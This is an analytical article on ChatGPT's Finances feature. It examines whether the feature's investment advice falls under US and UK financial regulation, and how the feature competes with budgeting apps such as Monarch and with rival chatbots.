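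Banks and budgeting apps already hold the same records, and OpenAI's copy is one more that someone could steal. Chris Powell, head of deposits at Citizens Bank, told Money that sharing private information with companies outside finance is a concern because they are less closely regulated. His bank has an interest in that argument, and regulation would not have prevented most of the scams described here once a thief had the data.

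Multi-factor login is the most useful step for most people because it takes a few minutes and does not limit what Finances can do. Someone who wants help with a single decision can also link only the relevant accounts, then disconnect them and delete the conversation.

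## Whether ChatGPT is giving regulated financial advice

ChatGPT may be giving regulated investment advice when it recommends how to divide a portfolio, but probably not when it draws up a budget or ranks a user's debts. The main US law, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, covers paid advice about securities, which include shares, bonds and funds. By early December 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, had not publicly said whether OpenAI must register because of the Finances feature.

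### The test in the Investment Advisers Act

The *Investment Advisers Act of 1940* defines an investment adviser as a person in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. A company counts as a person, so OpenAI could be an adviser even though ChatGPT could not. Advisers generally have to register, and they owe their clients a fiduciary duty.

Suppose a Plus subscriber has $100,000 in shares, a $6,000 credit card balance at 24% interest and a $9,000 car loan at 7%. ChatGPT gives three pieces of advice:

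- Spend no more than $450 a month on dining.
- Pay off the credit card before the car loan.
- Move 20% of the portfolio, or $20,000, into bond funds.

| Part of the test | Dining budget | Card before car loan | 20% into bond funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice about securities | No | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| In the business of giving it | Not relevant | Not relevant | Arguably |
| Compensation | Not relevant | Not relevant | Probably, from a subscriber |
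| **Covered by the Act** | **No** | **Almost certainly not** | **Possibly** |

The budget is only about spending, so the Act does not apply. This is slightly less obvious for the debt advice, because the Act's definition of a security includes "any note" and any "evidence of indebtedness", which, read literally, could include a car loan. But the subscriber is repaying the loan rather than investing in it, and in Reves v. Ernst & Young (1990), the Supreme Court read a similar definition in another securities law as excluding ordinary consumer loans.

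A small change can bring such an answer within the Act. If ChatGPT suggests selling $6,000 of shares to pay off the card, it is advising on a sale of securities. Moving spare cash into a money market fund is also an investment in securities, unlike moving it into a savings account, though the two may look almost the same to someone who just wants more interest.

### Whether OpenAI is in the business of advising

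The recommendation to buy bond funds is clearly about securities, so the harder question is whether OpenAI is in the business of giving such advice. SEC staff, in *Applicability of the Investment Advisers Act to Financial Planners*, a 1987 statement developed with state regulators, said that a company is in the business if it does any of these things:

- presents itself as an investment adviser or as a provider of investment advice
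- receives a clearly definable charge for advice about securities
- gives specific investment advice on more than rare, isolated occasions

OpenAI says it is not an adviser and does not charge separately for investment advice. The main problem with its claim not to be an adviser is how often ChatGPT gives specific advice. SEC staff counted a recommendation as specific if it gave percentages for categories such as high-yield bonds or growth stock funds, even without naming a fund. That definition covers "move 20% into bond funds" but not general advice to hold some securities, life insurance and tangible assets.

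Such answers are probably common. In the lifetime simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 readily recommended how much to hold in stocks. If one million people used Finances and one in a thousand asked for such a recommendation each month, ChatGPT would give 1,000 a month. The Act can apply to a company even if advice is not its main business.

OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool, like a spreadsheet, and that users decide what to do with the results. Finances weakens that argument, because a spreadsheet maker does not collect customers' holdings and write recommendations about them. OpenAI's help page suggests fairly neutral investment questions, such as "How is my portfolio allocated?", but a user can easily then ask what to change.

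The Act makes an exception for lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers whose investment advice is incidental to their profession, and a similar one for brokers, but none for software companies. However, the 1987 statement is only the staff's view, and a court could define the business of advising more narrowly.

### Lowe v. SEC and the exclusion for publishers

The Act also excludes publishers of genuine newspapers, magazines and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". The leading case on this exclusion is Lowe v. SEC (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory company after he was convicted of offenses that included misappropriating a client's funds. He kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop him.

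The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Lowe. It found that Congress had mainly wanted to regulate "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns" and had tried to avoid licensing the press. Lowe's newsletters offered the same commentary to every subscriber, and nothing suggested he used them to promote shares he owned. His record did not disqualify him, because only the publication had to be genuine. The Court also thought fraud and undue pressure were dangers of personal communications, not of publications sold openly to the public.

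Some of ChatGPT's answers resemble Lowe's newsletters. If 10,000 people ask whether bonds are usually less risky than shares, they will get much the same explanation, which they could also find in a magazine. Even then, the exclusion fits poorly, because ChatGPT writes each answer on request rather than publishing it on a schedule.

Personalized answers in Finances fit the exclusion much less well. Account data makes ChatGPT's advice more useful, but it also weakens OpenAI's claim to be a publisher. ChatGPT can look up one subscriber's $100,000 in shares and recommend moving $20,000 of it, in an answer that only the subscriber sees. The trial court in Lowe's case had also barred him from running a direct "hot line" for subscribers who wanted personal advice. Finances is more like that hot line than the newsletter, but Lowe did not contest the ban, so the Supreme Court did not rule on it.

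OpenAI could also argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers. Three justices in Lowe thought the Act covered the newsletters but that applying it to them violated the First Amendment. They still accepted licensing for someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment based on that client's circumstances. In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Court became more skeptical of giving professionals' speech less protection. OpenAI's constitutional argument may therefore be stronger than its argument that it is a publisher.

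### Automated advisers that have registered

Using software instead of a person does not exempt a company from the Act. Betterment, which builds and manages portfolios automatically, has registered with the SEC. In 2017, SEC staff said that such "robo-advisers" owe clients a fiduciary duty, and discussed how they should explain their algorithms and collect enough information to give suitable advice.

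In 2023, Betterment paid $9 million to settle SEC charges over an automated service that sells investments at a loss to reduce a client's taxes. The SEC said that Betterment had misdescribed the service, and that coding errors and other problems had cost more than 25,000 accounts about $4 million in potential tax benefits. Betterment was responsible even though no human adviser had chosen the trades.

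Betterment trades for its clients, which Finances cannot do. But the Act covers advice even if the client carries it out.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has registered a product that looks more like ChatGPT, called Coinbase Advisor. It launched for paying US members on June 16, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Expands App With AI Investment Adviser and Developer Platform*. Coinbase says the chat-based service can create a portfolio tailored to a customer's goals. DIGIT, a technology news site, contrasted Coinbase Advisor with most AI chatbots, whose makers say the answers are not professional investment advice.

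Coinbase's registration suggests that an AI chatbot can operate under the Act, but it does not prove that OpenAI must register, because Coinbase openly sells investment advice and OpenAI says it does not.

### Disclaimers, subscriptions and free accounts

OpenAI's disclaimer helps show that the company does not present itself as an adviser. But it does not change how often ChatGPT gives specific advice, and giving such advice regularly is enough on its own under the SEC staff's test. A similar disclaimer would not exempt a human planner who charged $20 a month for portfolio recommendations from registering. The Investment Advisers Act also voids any contract term that waives compliance with it.

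The disclaimer could matter more in a private lawsuit, where a court might ask whether the user had good reason to rely on ChatGPT's answer.

A subscription probably counts as compensation. Achievable, an exam preparation company, explains that under the 1987 statement, compensation can be a commission, a single fee for several services or any other economic benefit. A Plus subscriber's $20 is enough even though it pays for image generation and many other tools as well as Finances.

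OpenAI's best reply is that Finances has been free since October, so subscribers are paying for something else. That is reasonable, though subscribers still get higher limits and probably a better model for their financial questions.

Free users pay nothing, but an adviser's compensation can come from someone other than the person advised. SecuritiesCE, a training provider, gives the example of a firm that advises Coca-Cola's employees on their retirement accounts and bills Coca-Cola. The firm is still an adviser because Coca-Cola pays it for the advice.

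Advertising is a weaker case for compensation, because advertisers pay OpenAI for space below an answer and not for the answer. The link between payment and advice would be much closer if OpenAI earned a fee each time a user bought a fund that ChatGPT had recommended. The case would be weaker still for a free user who had chosen the version without ads, because OpenAI might gain only training data or a future subscriber. Treating either as compensation would be a novel reading of the Act.

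The Act could therefore cover an answer to a Plus subscriber but not the same answer to a free user. A report Congress received in 1940, which the Supreme Court quoted in Lowe, said that states apparently exempted free advice because regulating it seemed impractical. That reasoning makes much less sense for a product with hundreds of millions of users than for a tip from a neighbor.

Even if the Investment Advisers Act applied, users would gain little in court. In Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can use the Act to cancel an advisory contract and recover what they paid, but not to claim damages for bad advice. A Plus subscriber who lost $4,400 by following bad advice could probably recover only some subscription fees under the Act. Registration would mainly let the SEC examine OpenAI's advice and penalize the company for breaches.

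### OpenAI's rule for its own customers

OpenAI states on its help page that ChatGPT is not a registered investment adviser. This accurately describes its legal status, but a company that has to register cannot avoid that duty by saying it has not registered.

OpenAI has a stricter rule for people who build products with its models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit customers from building or offering AI tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Customers may also not imply that the AI has professional credentials.

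The previous version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (October 2025) banned the "provision" of such advice and gave legal and medical advice as examples. The new wording is clearer for ordinary users, because someone who asks about their own portfolio is not offering a tool to others. OpenAI's summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), does not list this change separately.

A start-up would break OpenAI's rules if it used the company's models to give advice that requires a license without involving a licensed adviser. That could include reading customers' brokerage accounts and recommending how much to hold in bonds, which is much the same as what Finances can do.

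This is not necessarily a contradiction, because the policy applies to OpenAI's customers, not to OpenAI, and does not say which advice requires a license. OpenAI can argue that Finances only gives information that nobody needs a license to provide, but the start-up could then say the same about its own product.

In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson read the 2025 version of the usage policy as an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability, and noted that people could still ask ChatGPT for financial advice. Bloomberg Government similarly described such terms as a way for AI companies to shift liability to users. Whether the Advisers Act applies depends on what OpenAI does, so neither the help page nor the usage policy can settle it.

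### What the SEC and Congress did in 2026

The SEC has discussed AI advice but hasn't decided when the company behind a chatbot has to register. Brian Daly, who directs the agency's investment management division, says it is an open question whether a model would "require registration as an investment adviser," according to a legal update on JD Supra. In February he said that funds and advisers might one day use AI agents to discuss fund disclosures with ordinary investors (Jarvis, *SEC Official Floats Using AI In Adviser-Retail Investor Chats*, 2026). He has also told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI (The Professions Cloud, *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance*, 2026).

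SEC chairman Paul Atkins favors giving new technology room to develop. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) cited the agency's flexible treatment of electronic trading in the 1990s as a model. FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets* lists four areas where he outlined possible rules. They concern trading, settlement and crypto products on blockchains, and none covers chatbots that advise consumers.

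The main inquiry in Congress has been about AI agents that trade. On June 23, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to Atkins about brokers that let customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Foster and Sherman, who led the letter, asked for the SEC's views on investment advice as well as trading (*Request for Information re Agentic Trading*, 2026). They also asked what responsibilities AI developers have and whether existing law is sufficient (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026).

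The letter contained 13 questions and set a July 31 deadline. The elmerdata.ai blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026) found no public reply as of August 13. An answer about developers' responsibilities could matter to OpenAI, although Finances cannot place trades.

Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's enforcement chief has named two kinds of AI fraud the agency's lawyers are looking for, the use of AI to deceive people on social media and companies' failure to properly disclose their own use of AI. Neither is the same as giving investment advice without registering.

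This silence is convenient for OpenAI but gives it little security, because a future SEC chairman could interpret the same 1940 law more strictly without Congress changing it.

### Privacy, consumer protection and state law

Shannon Reid of Osaic called ChatGPT "totally unregulated" in her interview with Cohen. That is too strong, because several laws can apply to Finances even if the Advisers Act does not:

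| Law | What it could cover | Main enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Privacy notices, data sharing and security | Federal Trade Commission, for most companies that are not banks |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | False or misleading claims and unfair practices | Federal Trade Commission |
| Consumer Financial Protection Act | Unfair, deceptive or abusive treatment, including in debt advice | CFPB and states |
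| State securities laws | Investment advice | State securities regulators |
| State consumer protection laws | Misleading claims and unfair practices | State attorneys general |

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial institutions to protect customers' data, explain their privacy practices and let customers opt out of some sharing with outside companies. The law counts many companies that are not banks as financial institutions, including some that process financial data or give financial advice. OpenAI may well qualify because of its Finances feature, but it lists no separate privacy notice for the feature, so it is unclear whether OpenAI thinks it qualifies.

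The opt-out right covers sharing with other companies, so it would not stop OpenAI from training its own models on a user's conversations. But the Act also limits what a company can do with data it receives from a financial institution. If those limits apply to data from Plaid, OpenAI might be allowed to use a customer's transactions only for the service the customer requested. OpenAI's terms do not clearly rule out training on account data, but these limits would give users a legal argument against it.

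The Act's security rule generally requires covered companies to encrypt customer data and use multi-factor login for anyone who accesses it. They also have to report a breach to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 30 days of discovering it if it exposes the unencrypted data of at least 500 people.

The FTC can also act against deceptive claims by almost any company. If OpenAI broke its promise to delete bank data after a user disconnects, the FTC could bring a case without showing that OpenAI was an investment adviser. In 2024, the FTC accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. OpenAI has avoided making a similar advertising claim and says that ChatGPT does not replace a professional.

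The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim unless the company has also broken a more specific rule or order. A mistake in one user's budget would be a poor basis for a case, because the FTC looks for misleading claims or unfair practices.

The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010, which the CFPB enforces, covers some of what the Advisers Act leaves out. It applies to companies that advise people on their individual finances, including on managing debt, so it could cover the advice to pay the credit card before the car loan. It bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices but does not make the company a fiduciary.

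The CFPB is less able to use these powers than it was when Congress created them. Congress cut the limit on the bureau's funding by almost half in 2025, and the administration has scaled back much of its work. State attorneys general can still enforce parts of the same federal law and their own states' bans on deceptive practices.

States also regulate investment advisers, and some of their definitions fit Finances fairly well. In Illinois, *815 ILCS 5/2.11* covers financial planners and others who provide investment advice for compensation as an "integral component" of other financial services. A product that combines budgeting, debt planning and portfolio advice could fit that definition, but one that only offers budgeting would not.

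OpenAI's publisher argument would probably face the same difficulty under state law. Commentary on securities legislation from the Maine Legislature, for instance, quotes the Supreme Court's distinction between personalized advice and general publications.

### The UK's rules

The UK defines regulated advice differently, which could complicate a launch there. A company generally commits a crime if it gives regulated financial advice as a business without authorization from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or an exemption.

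UK law would probably treat two of the subscriber's three answers differently from US law:

| Answer | US Investment Advisers Act | UK rules |
|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than $450 a month on dining | Not covered | Generally not regulated |
| Pay off the credit card before the car loan | Almost certainly not covered | May count as debt counselling, which needs authorization |
| Move 20% of the portfolio into bond funds | Possibly covered | Generally not regulated unless it points to a particular investment |

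British rules on investment advice focus on recommendations of particular investments, so ChatGPT could probably suggest holding more bonds in general. Naming a bond fund for the user to buy would be much more likely to count as regulated advice. Debt advice could be a regulatory problem in Britain as soon as the feature launches there, though it raises few problems under the US Advisers Act.

Since April 2026, the FCA has also allowed targeted support, which falls between general information and full personal advice. An authorized firm can identify a group of customers in similar circumstances and suggest something suitable for the group. For example, it might suggest a diversified fund to customers who have large cash savings, no expensive debts and no plans to spend the money soon. The firm does not have to assess each customer's full circumstances, but it must explain that the suggestion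 is for people like them and is not individual advice.

Supporters of Finances say that many people cannot afford a financial adviser. Targeted support addresses the same problem in Britain, and the US has no equivalent category. However, the FCA designed targeted support for pensions and investments, so that category would not authorize ChatGPT to give debt advice.

It is also an awkward fit for Finances, because the appeal of linking accounts is getting answers about your own situation. If ChatGPT used a customer's salary, mortgage and spending to recommend a particular fund, that could count as full personal advice rather than a group suggestion.

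Authorization would generally let British users take complaints about ChatGPT to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and can order a firm to pay compensation. ChatGPT's American users don't have this option.

OpenAI could seek authorization or work with a firm that already has it. A simpler option would be a UK version limited to spending, bills and subscriptions, with the bank connection run by an authorized provider. OpenAI would then have to make sure ChatGPT did not recommend a fund when a user asked what to do with their savings.

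## What the feature has done to budgeting apps and other rivals

Finances had done no visible damage to budgeting apps by December 2026. Monarch, a paid app with more than 500,000 subscribers, grew about as fast in the first nine months of 2026 as in 2025. But only paying ChatGPT subscribers could link accounts before October, so the apps have competed with a free version for just two months. Free apps that depend on selling their users loans and credit cards are probably the most exposed to it.

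### Two forecasts

According to one forecast, ChatGPT will take over the basic tasks of a budgeting app, such as adding up spending and listing subscriptions, and raise the cost of winning new customers. *The Money Prompt*, a November report from the payments news and research company PYMNTS, tends to support this forecast. It describes chatbots as a new "front door" for money questions and found that four in ten people who use AI to manage money say it has fully or mostly replaced their previous approach. That approach could have been a web search or a spreadsheet, so the figure doesn't show that anyone canceled a budgeting app.

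*Monarch Money*, a company profile by Sacra, which researches private companies, gives an economic reason for the same worry. Sacra sees the biggest threat to Monarch in large companies that offer budgeting as one feature of a bigger business and don't need to profit from it. Sacra was referring to Intuit, Rocket Companies and the retirement firm Empower, but the argument applies at least as well to OpenAI.

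A free rival can hurt an app even if none of the app's customers leave. Suppose an app spends $80 on advertising for each new subscriber, who pays $100 a year. Ignoring other costs, it earns the $80 back in about ten months. If half of the people who would have signed up use ChatGPT instead, each new subscriber costs $160 in advertising, which takes about 19 months to earn back. The app may not be able to advertise to those people in ChatGPT either, because OpenAI can refuse ads from companies that compete with it.

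Others predict that people who care about budgeting will want a product made for it. App makers naturally hold this view. Monarch argues that free competitors earn money by selling data or by advertising financial products that may not suit the user, whereas charging a subscription gives Monarch a reason to build something people will pay for. Sacra adds that customers spend hours linking accounts, fixing categories and writing rules, and are reluctant to start again elsewhere.

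Both forecasts could come true. The work customers have put into a budgeting app gives them a reason to stay, but it does nothing to attract a 24-year-old who has never had a budget and already has ChatGPT on their phone.

### What the products do and cost

Monarch's site lists its price as about $15 a month or $100 a year. The exact figures below, and the prices of YNAB and Copilot Money (unrelated to Microsoft's Copilot), come from Sacra.

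| Product | Price | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | Free, or included in paid ChatGPT plans from Go upward | Questions in ordinary language, spending, subscriptions, net worth, portfolio, credit score |
| Monarch | $14.99 a month or $99.99 a year; $199 a year for the Plus tier | Budgets, goals, transaction rules, separate logins for a household, investments, credit score |
| Rocket Money | Free basic version, with a paid premium plan | Subscription cancellation, bill negotiation, budgets, automatic saving, credit monitoring |
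| YNAB | $109 a year | A hands-on budgeting method with workshops, and sharing with up to six people |
| Copilot Money | $13 a month or $95 a year | Spending and budget tracking with a polished design, popular with Apple users |

In May, one month of ChatGPT Pro cost as much as a year of Monarch. In June, Finances became available on Plus, which costs $240 a year. That is still more than twice the price of Monarch's basic plan, though Plus also includes many other tools. Finances has therefore been cheaper than the paid apps only since October, except for people who were already paying for ChatGPT.

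The apps' clearest advantage is shared budgets. Two partners can each log in to Monarch under one subscription and label accounts and transactions as personal, the partner's or shared. They can both see the joint grocery bill without merging all their money. OpenAI's launch announcement describes nothing similar, and none of the nine widgets on the Finances dashboard is a shared view. A couple could share one ChatGPT login, but each could then read the other's conversations.

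Monarch also handles corrections differently. A customer can set a rule that splits every Costco charge between groceries, household goods and children's things, or one that hides Venmo reimbursements from the budget so that repayments from friends don't count as income. Telling ChatGPT about a repayment is easier than writing a rule, but a fixed rule treats every matching transaction the same way, which is harder to guarantee with a language model.

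A card statement may show only "Amazon" and $86, so a budgeting app needs another source to identify the items. Monarch's browser extension can sort Amazon and Target orders item by item, so $50 of diapers and a $36 toy go in different categories. Monarch also connects to banks through three data aggregators, Plaid, Finicity and MX, and lets customers switch if one connection keeps failing. Finances relies on Plaid for bank accounts, so its users have to wait for a repair when a connection fails.

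Rocket Money can cancel an unused gym membership, while Finances can only find it. According to Sacra's *Budgeting Apps as Acquisition Funnels*, Rocket Money reports more than 10 million members and over $2.5 billion in savings, an average of up to $250 per member. Its advantage in canceling subscriptions may not last, because Plus and Pro subscribers can already let ChatGPT work on some websites that require a login, outside Finances.

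The products are becoming more alike. By November, Finances had savings goals and a weekly update, which Monarch also has. Monarch has added an assistant that answers questions in ordinary language. Customers seem to expect this. EMARKETER's *AI is increasingly part of how consumers manage their finances* reports a Plaid study in which 52% of US consumers expected finance apps to use AI. All of these companies will find it difficult to charge much for a spending chart. Household sharing and item-level detail are better reasons to pay, at least until OpenAI offers them too.

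### Why Mint closed

Mint was the best-known free budgeting app. Intuit bought it in 2009 and shut it in early 2024 after years of stagnation, according to The Paypers' *Monarch secures USD 75 million in funding* (2025). Intuit had announced the closure in November 2023.

Mint earned money from ads and from referring users to credit cards and loans. Sacra's *Monarch resembles data-heavy SaaS* puts Mint's revenue at only about $2 to $3 per user. Collecting data from thousands of banks was expensive, and connections often broke, so Mint had little money left to improve the product. Sacra notes that Val Agostino, Mint's first product manager, later co-founded Monarch and chose to charge customers instead.

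Monarch was one of the apps that gained most when Mint closed. It reported that the number of new users doubled right after the announcement and that its subscriber base grew 20-fold over the following year. This supports the app makers' forecast, since many people who had budgeted for free were willing to pay. But it is weak evidence of what most Mint users did, as they may have moved to another free tool or stopped budgeting.

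Intuit also kept offering free budgeting by steering Mint's users to Credit Karma, its credit score and loan comparison service, where budgeting can bring in customers for loans, cards and tax filing. A free budgeting tool can last if another business pays for it, and OpenAI has two such businesses, subscriptions and advertising.

Advertising alone might not cover the cost of Finances. In August, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in less than $1 per user a year. If Sacra's figure for Mint is also annual, OpenAI earns less per user from ads than Mint did. OpenAI also has to pay for running AI models as well as for bank data. However, its average includes users worldwide, many of whom never see an ad. OpenAI may also accept losses on Finances if people who have linked their accounts are less likely to switch to another chatbot.

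### Growth, prices and closures since May

The most useful figures so far come from Monarch. On October 1, the day before Finances began reaching free users, Monarch (2026) announced that it had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue. This is what current subscriptions would bring in over a year, so for a growing company it is higher than the revenue collected in the past 12 months.

Sacra estimates that the figure doubled from $30 million at the end of 2024 to $60 million at the end of 2025. It then rose by two-thirds in nine months, a pace that would almost double it again over a full year, so there is no sign of a slowdown.

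The often-quoted figure of one million Monarch users dates from March 2026, according to Sacra, two months before Finances launched, and it includes partners who share a subscription. Monarch had just over 500,000 paying subscribers at the time. It probably has many more now, because $100 million would require about a million people paying $100 a year. The number could still be well below a million, since some customers pay monthly or have the $199 plan, and Monarch also sells to financial advisers and employers.

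These figures are good news for Monarch but a weak test of the effect of Finances. More than four of the nine months came before the May launch, including January, when many people start budgeting. Annual plans also delay the drop in subscriber numbers, since someone who paid for a year in September and switched to ChatGPT in October would still count as a Monarch subscriber until the following September. New sign-ups would show the effect of a free rival much sooner than total revenue.

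Monarch does not seem to be competing on price. Its basic plan still costs about $100 a year, and it has added a more expensive tier for people who want to test decisions, for example by seeing how buying a house in two years would affect their retirement. It has offered first-year discounts of up to 50%, but discounts are a common way to win customers from any competitor.

Along with the revenue figure, Monarch announced its purchase of MBI, formerly HMBradley, which has experience in consumer banking and automatic money transfers. Sacra expects this to help Monarch move beyond tracking, for instance by moving spare cash into savings, which Finances cannot do.

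However, perhaps few people want a machine to move their money. In July to September 2026, PYMNTS found that 16% of consumers were interested in letting AI manage their money directly, down from 20% in September to November 2025. Customers may worry less about a transfer that follows a rule they have set than about one that an AI system decides on.

Share prices are a poor guide to the feature's effect on rivals. Monarch, YNAB and Copilot Money are private companies. Rocket Money belongs to Rocket Companies, which is mainly a mortgage business, and Credit Karma is one part of Intuit, so a change in interest rates or a weak tax season could easily affect the parent companies' share prices more than anything that happens to their budgeting tools. Shares in LPL Financial and Charles Schwab fell in September after fears about Meta's Muse, not Finances, and both companies mainly serve investors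 and advisers.

The closure most directly linked to Finances is Hiro's. The app shut down because OpenAI bought the company, not because its users had switched to ChatGPT.

### How many people use each assistant for money

PYMNTS has tracked Americans' use of AI for managing money since before Finances launched. Its *Money Prompt* report, based on 31,447 survey responses collected monthly from September 2025 to September 2026, found that ChatGPT's share fell after OpenAI introduced bank linking, while Gemini's and Claude's rose slightly.

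The table shows these shares next to general use of each chatbot, as measured in Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), a February survey of US adults.

| Assistant | Ever use it, for any purpose (Pew) | Use it for money, before ChatGPT's bank linking (PYMNTS) | Use it for money, after (PYMNTS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 17% | 15% |
| Gemini | 24% | 12% | 13% |
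| Claude | 6% | 3% | 4% |

PYMNTS is right that bank linking "has not lifted ChatGPT", but its survey could hardly have detected a lift. During the survey, only paying ChatGPT users could link a bank account, and only 4.5% of US consumers pay for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, according to PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026). Most people who linked an account were probably already asking ChatGPT about money, so the survey would have counted them both before and after they linked it.

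The survey also asks about the previous 12 months, so someone who asked ChatGPT for a budget in November 2025 and never returned would still count in September 2026. The latest round took place before Finances became free, so the rounds from October onward will be much more informative.

The feature probably didn't cause the fall from 17% to 15%, because few people could use it. Competition from Gemini is a more likely cause. Far fewer people use Gemini than ChatGPT overall, but it comes close to ChatGPT for money questions. PYMNTS's *Consumers Ask AI Twice* reports that, among people surveyed from April to September who used AI for money, 65% used ChatGPT and 52.9% used Gemini, so at least 18% used both. This suggests many people have not settled on one assistant, though linking a bank account to one could lead them to do so.

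The choice between ChatGPT and Gemini varies widely by age. Among Gen Z people who used AI for money, 75.4% used ChatGPT and 47.1% used Gemini. Gen X was almost evenly divided, and baby boomers and older people preferred Gemini by about five percentage points.

The market these companies are competing for has not grown much. In September 2025, 23.1% of consumers had used AI for help with their finances in the past year. The share rose to 26.7% in May 2026, then fell to 22.5% by September. These users also used AI for fewer financial tasks, an average of 1.8 in the summer of 2026 compared with 2.1 the previous fall. The most common tasks were comparing financial products and getting tips on saving, debt or credit, at 39% each, followed by creating a budget at 35%.

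Among people living paycheck to paycheck and struggling with bills, 20% used AI for money matters, compared with 27% of those not living paycheck to paycheck, even though a free tool should appeal most to people who cannot spare $100 a year for an app. Sacra describes Monarch's customers as fairly well-off households with several accounts, loans and investments. If Finances attracts the same kind of people, it will compete with paid apps more directly than OpenAI suggests when it talks about making the feature available to everyone.

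### Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Muse

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, introduced bank account connections through Plaid in April, a month before OpenAI introduced Finances. According to EMARKETER, the connections cover checking, savings, credit card and loan accounts.

The closest rival to Finances is Claude Personal Finance, which Anthropic began releasing as a test version on November 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) describes read-only access through Plaid to balances, credit limits and up to two years of transactions. The test version is open to US subscribers on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans. Free, Team and Enterprise users cannot use it, and Claude cannot see investment holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026).

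In Anthropic's example, a user with ten days until payday asks where the month's money went. Claude reports $4,309.37 in spending, including $1,024.51 on food and drink. It lists four payments due before payday and calculates that $1,393.22 will be left in checking. A user can check this kind of answer against a bank statement. Claude can also build a spending chart or a calendar of bills on request, so the user isn't limited to a fixed set of widgets.

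Claude's feature leaves out investment holdings, and Anthropic says it "isn't designed to give investment advice", while Finances shows a user's portfolio and answers questions about it. Leaving out holdings makes Claude less likely to give personal advice on securities, the kind most likely to count as regulated in the US, but it also makes the product less useful. Someone with $8,000 in checking, a $6,000 card balance and $100,000 in shares would appear to have only $2,000 after debt unless they told Claude about the shares.

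PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026) likewise found that Claude had fewer investment and credit features than Finances. Anthropic competes on trust instead. It promises no ads or sponsored recommendations, and it does not train its models on conversations in the Personal Finance section. Monarch, which costs about $100 a year, makes a similar promise, so Anthropic's approach may appeal to the same customers. But as long as Claude Personal Finance is limited to paying subscribers, it is a small threat to budgeting apps.

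Google could be a larger competitor. Gemini can analyze spending through Google Wallet, the company's payment app, according to *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026). PYMNTS dates Gemini's credit and spending insights to late September, so its survey mostly measured Gemini's popularity before they arrived, when Gemini was already gaining users for money questions.

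Meta's Muse has unsettled investors in brokerages and advisory firms, but that is a different market from household budgeting. Pew found in February that 14% of US adults used Meta AI, the company's chatbot, more than twice as many as used Claude. Meta would have a large audience for a budgeting feature if it offered one.

### The Intuit partnership

Finances doesn't sell its own loans or cards, but the link with Intuit OpenAI promised in May would let users act on ChatGPT's answers. A user who gets a credit card recommendation could check their odds of approval before applying. Someone who asks about the tax on a stock sale could get an estimate from Intuit and then book a local tax expert.

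OpenAI also listed Intuit support for linking accounts as "coming soon", and kept that label when it updated the announcement in late June. The main additions to Finances since then have been Experian credit data, free access and a Mac version. The Experian link gives ChatGPT access to a user's credit score and debts, which is part of what it would need to estimate approval odds. It still has no access to lenders' own approval rules, which Intuit may know more about through Credit Karma.

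OpenAI's announcement does not mention fees, but such partnerships usually earn money through referrals. A lender pays for each approved customer, and the companies that sent the customer share the payment. Suppose a bank pays $150 for each new cardholder and OpenAI keeps half. If two in every 100 Finances users open a card in a year, OpenAI earns $150 per 100 users, or $1.50 each. That is less than Mint earned per user. OpenAI would earn much more if people applied for cards more often, or from mortgages or tax services, which cost more and can support larger fees.

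The feature has a better starting point than Mint did, because comparing financial products is already one of the most common reasons people ask AI about money. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Now Helps You Pick a Credit Card* (2026) reported in August that Experian, the card issuer Synchrony and the payment company Klarna were betting that people now begin their search for these products in ChatGPT instead of on a bank's website.

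This threatens free finance services more than it threatens Monarch. Credit Karma and the comparison site NerdWallet earn money when people choose a card or loan through them, and Empower uses its free dashboard to find customers for its paid advisers. They lose that income if users choose in ChatGPT instead, even if the users keep their old dashboards. Monarch takes no referral fees, so it loses nothing when a subscriber finds a credit card elsewhere.

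Intuit could lose Credit Karma visitors to ChatGPT, but its partnership with OpenAI would let it earn some revenue from them there. That may make sense if people are moving to ChatGPT anyway. The risk for Intuit is that OpenAI learns which offers users accept and later deals with lenders directly.

### What Plaid gains

Plaid supplies bank connections to ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Monarch, so it can profit whichever of them people prefer. Sacra notes that Monarch pays more to Plaid and other data providers for each additional active user. If Plaid charges AI companies in a similar way, it is paid by three companies when one person links the same checking account to ChatGPT, Claude and Monarch.

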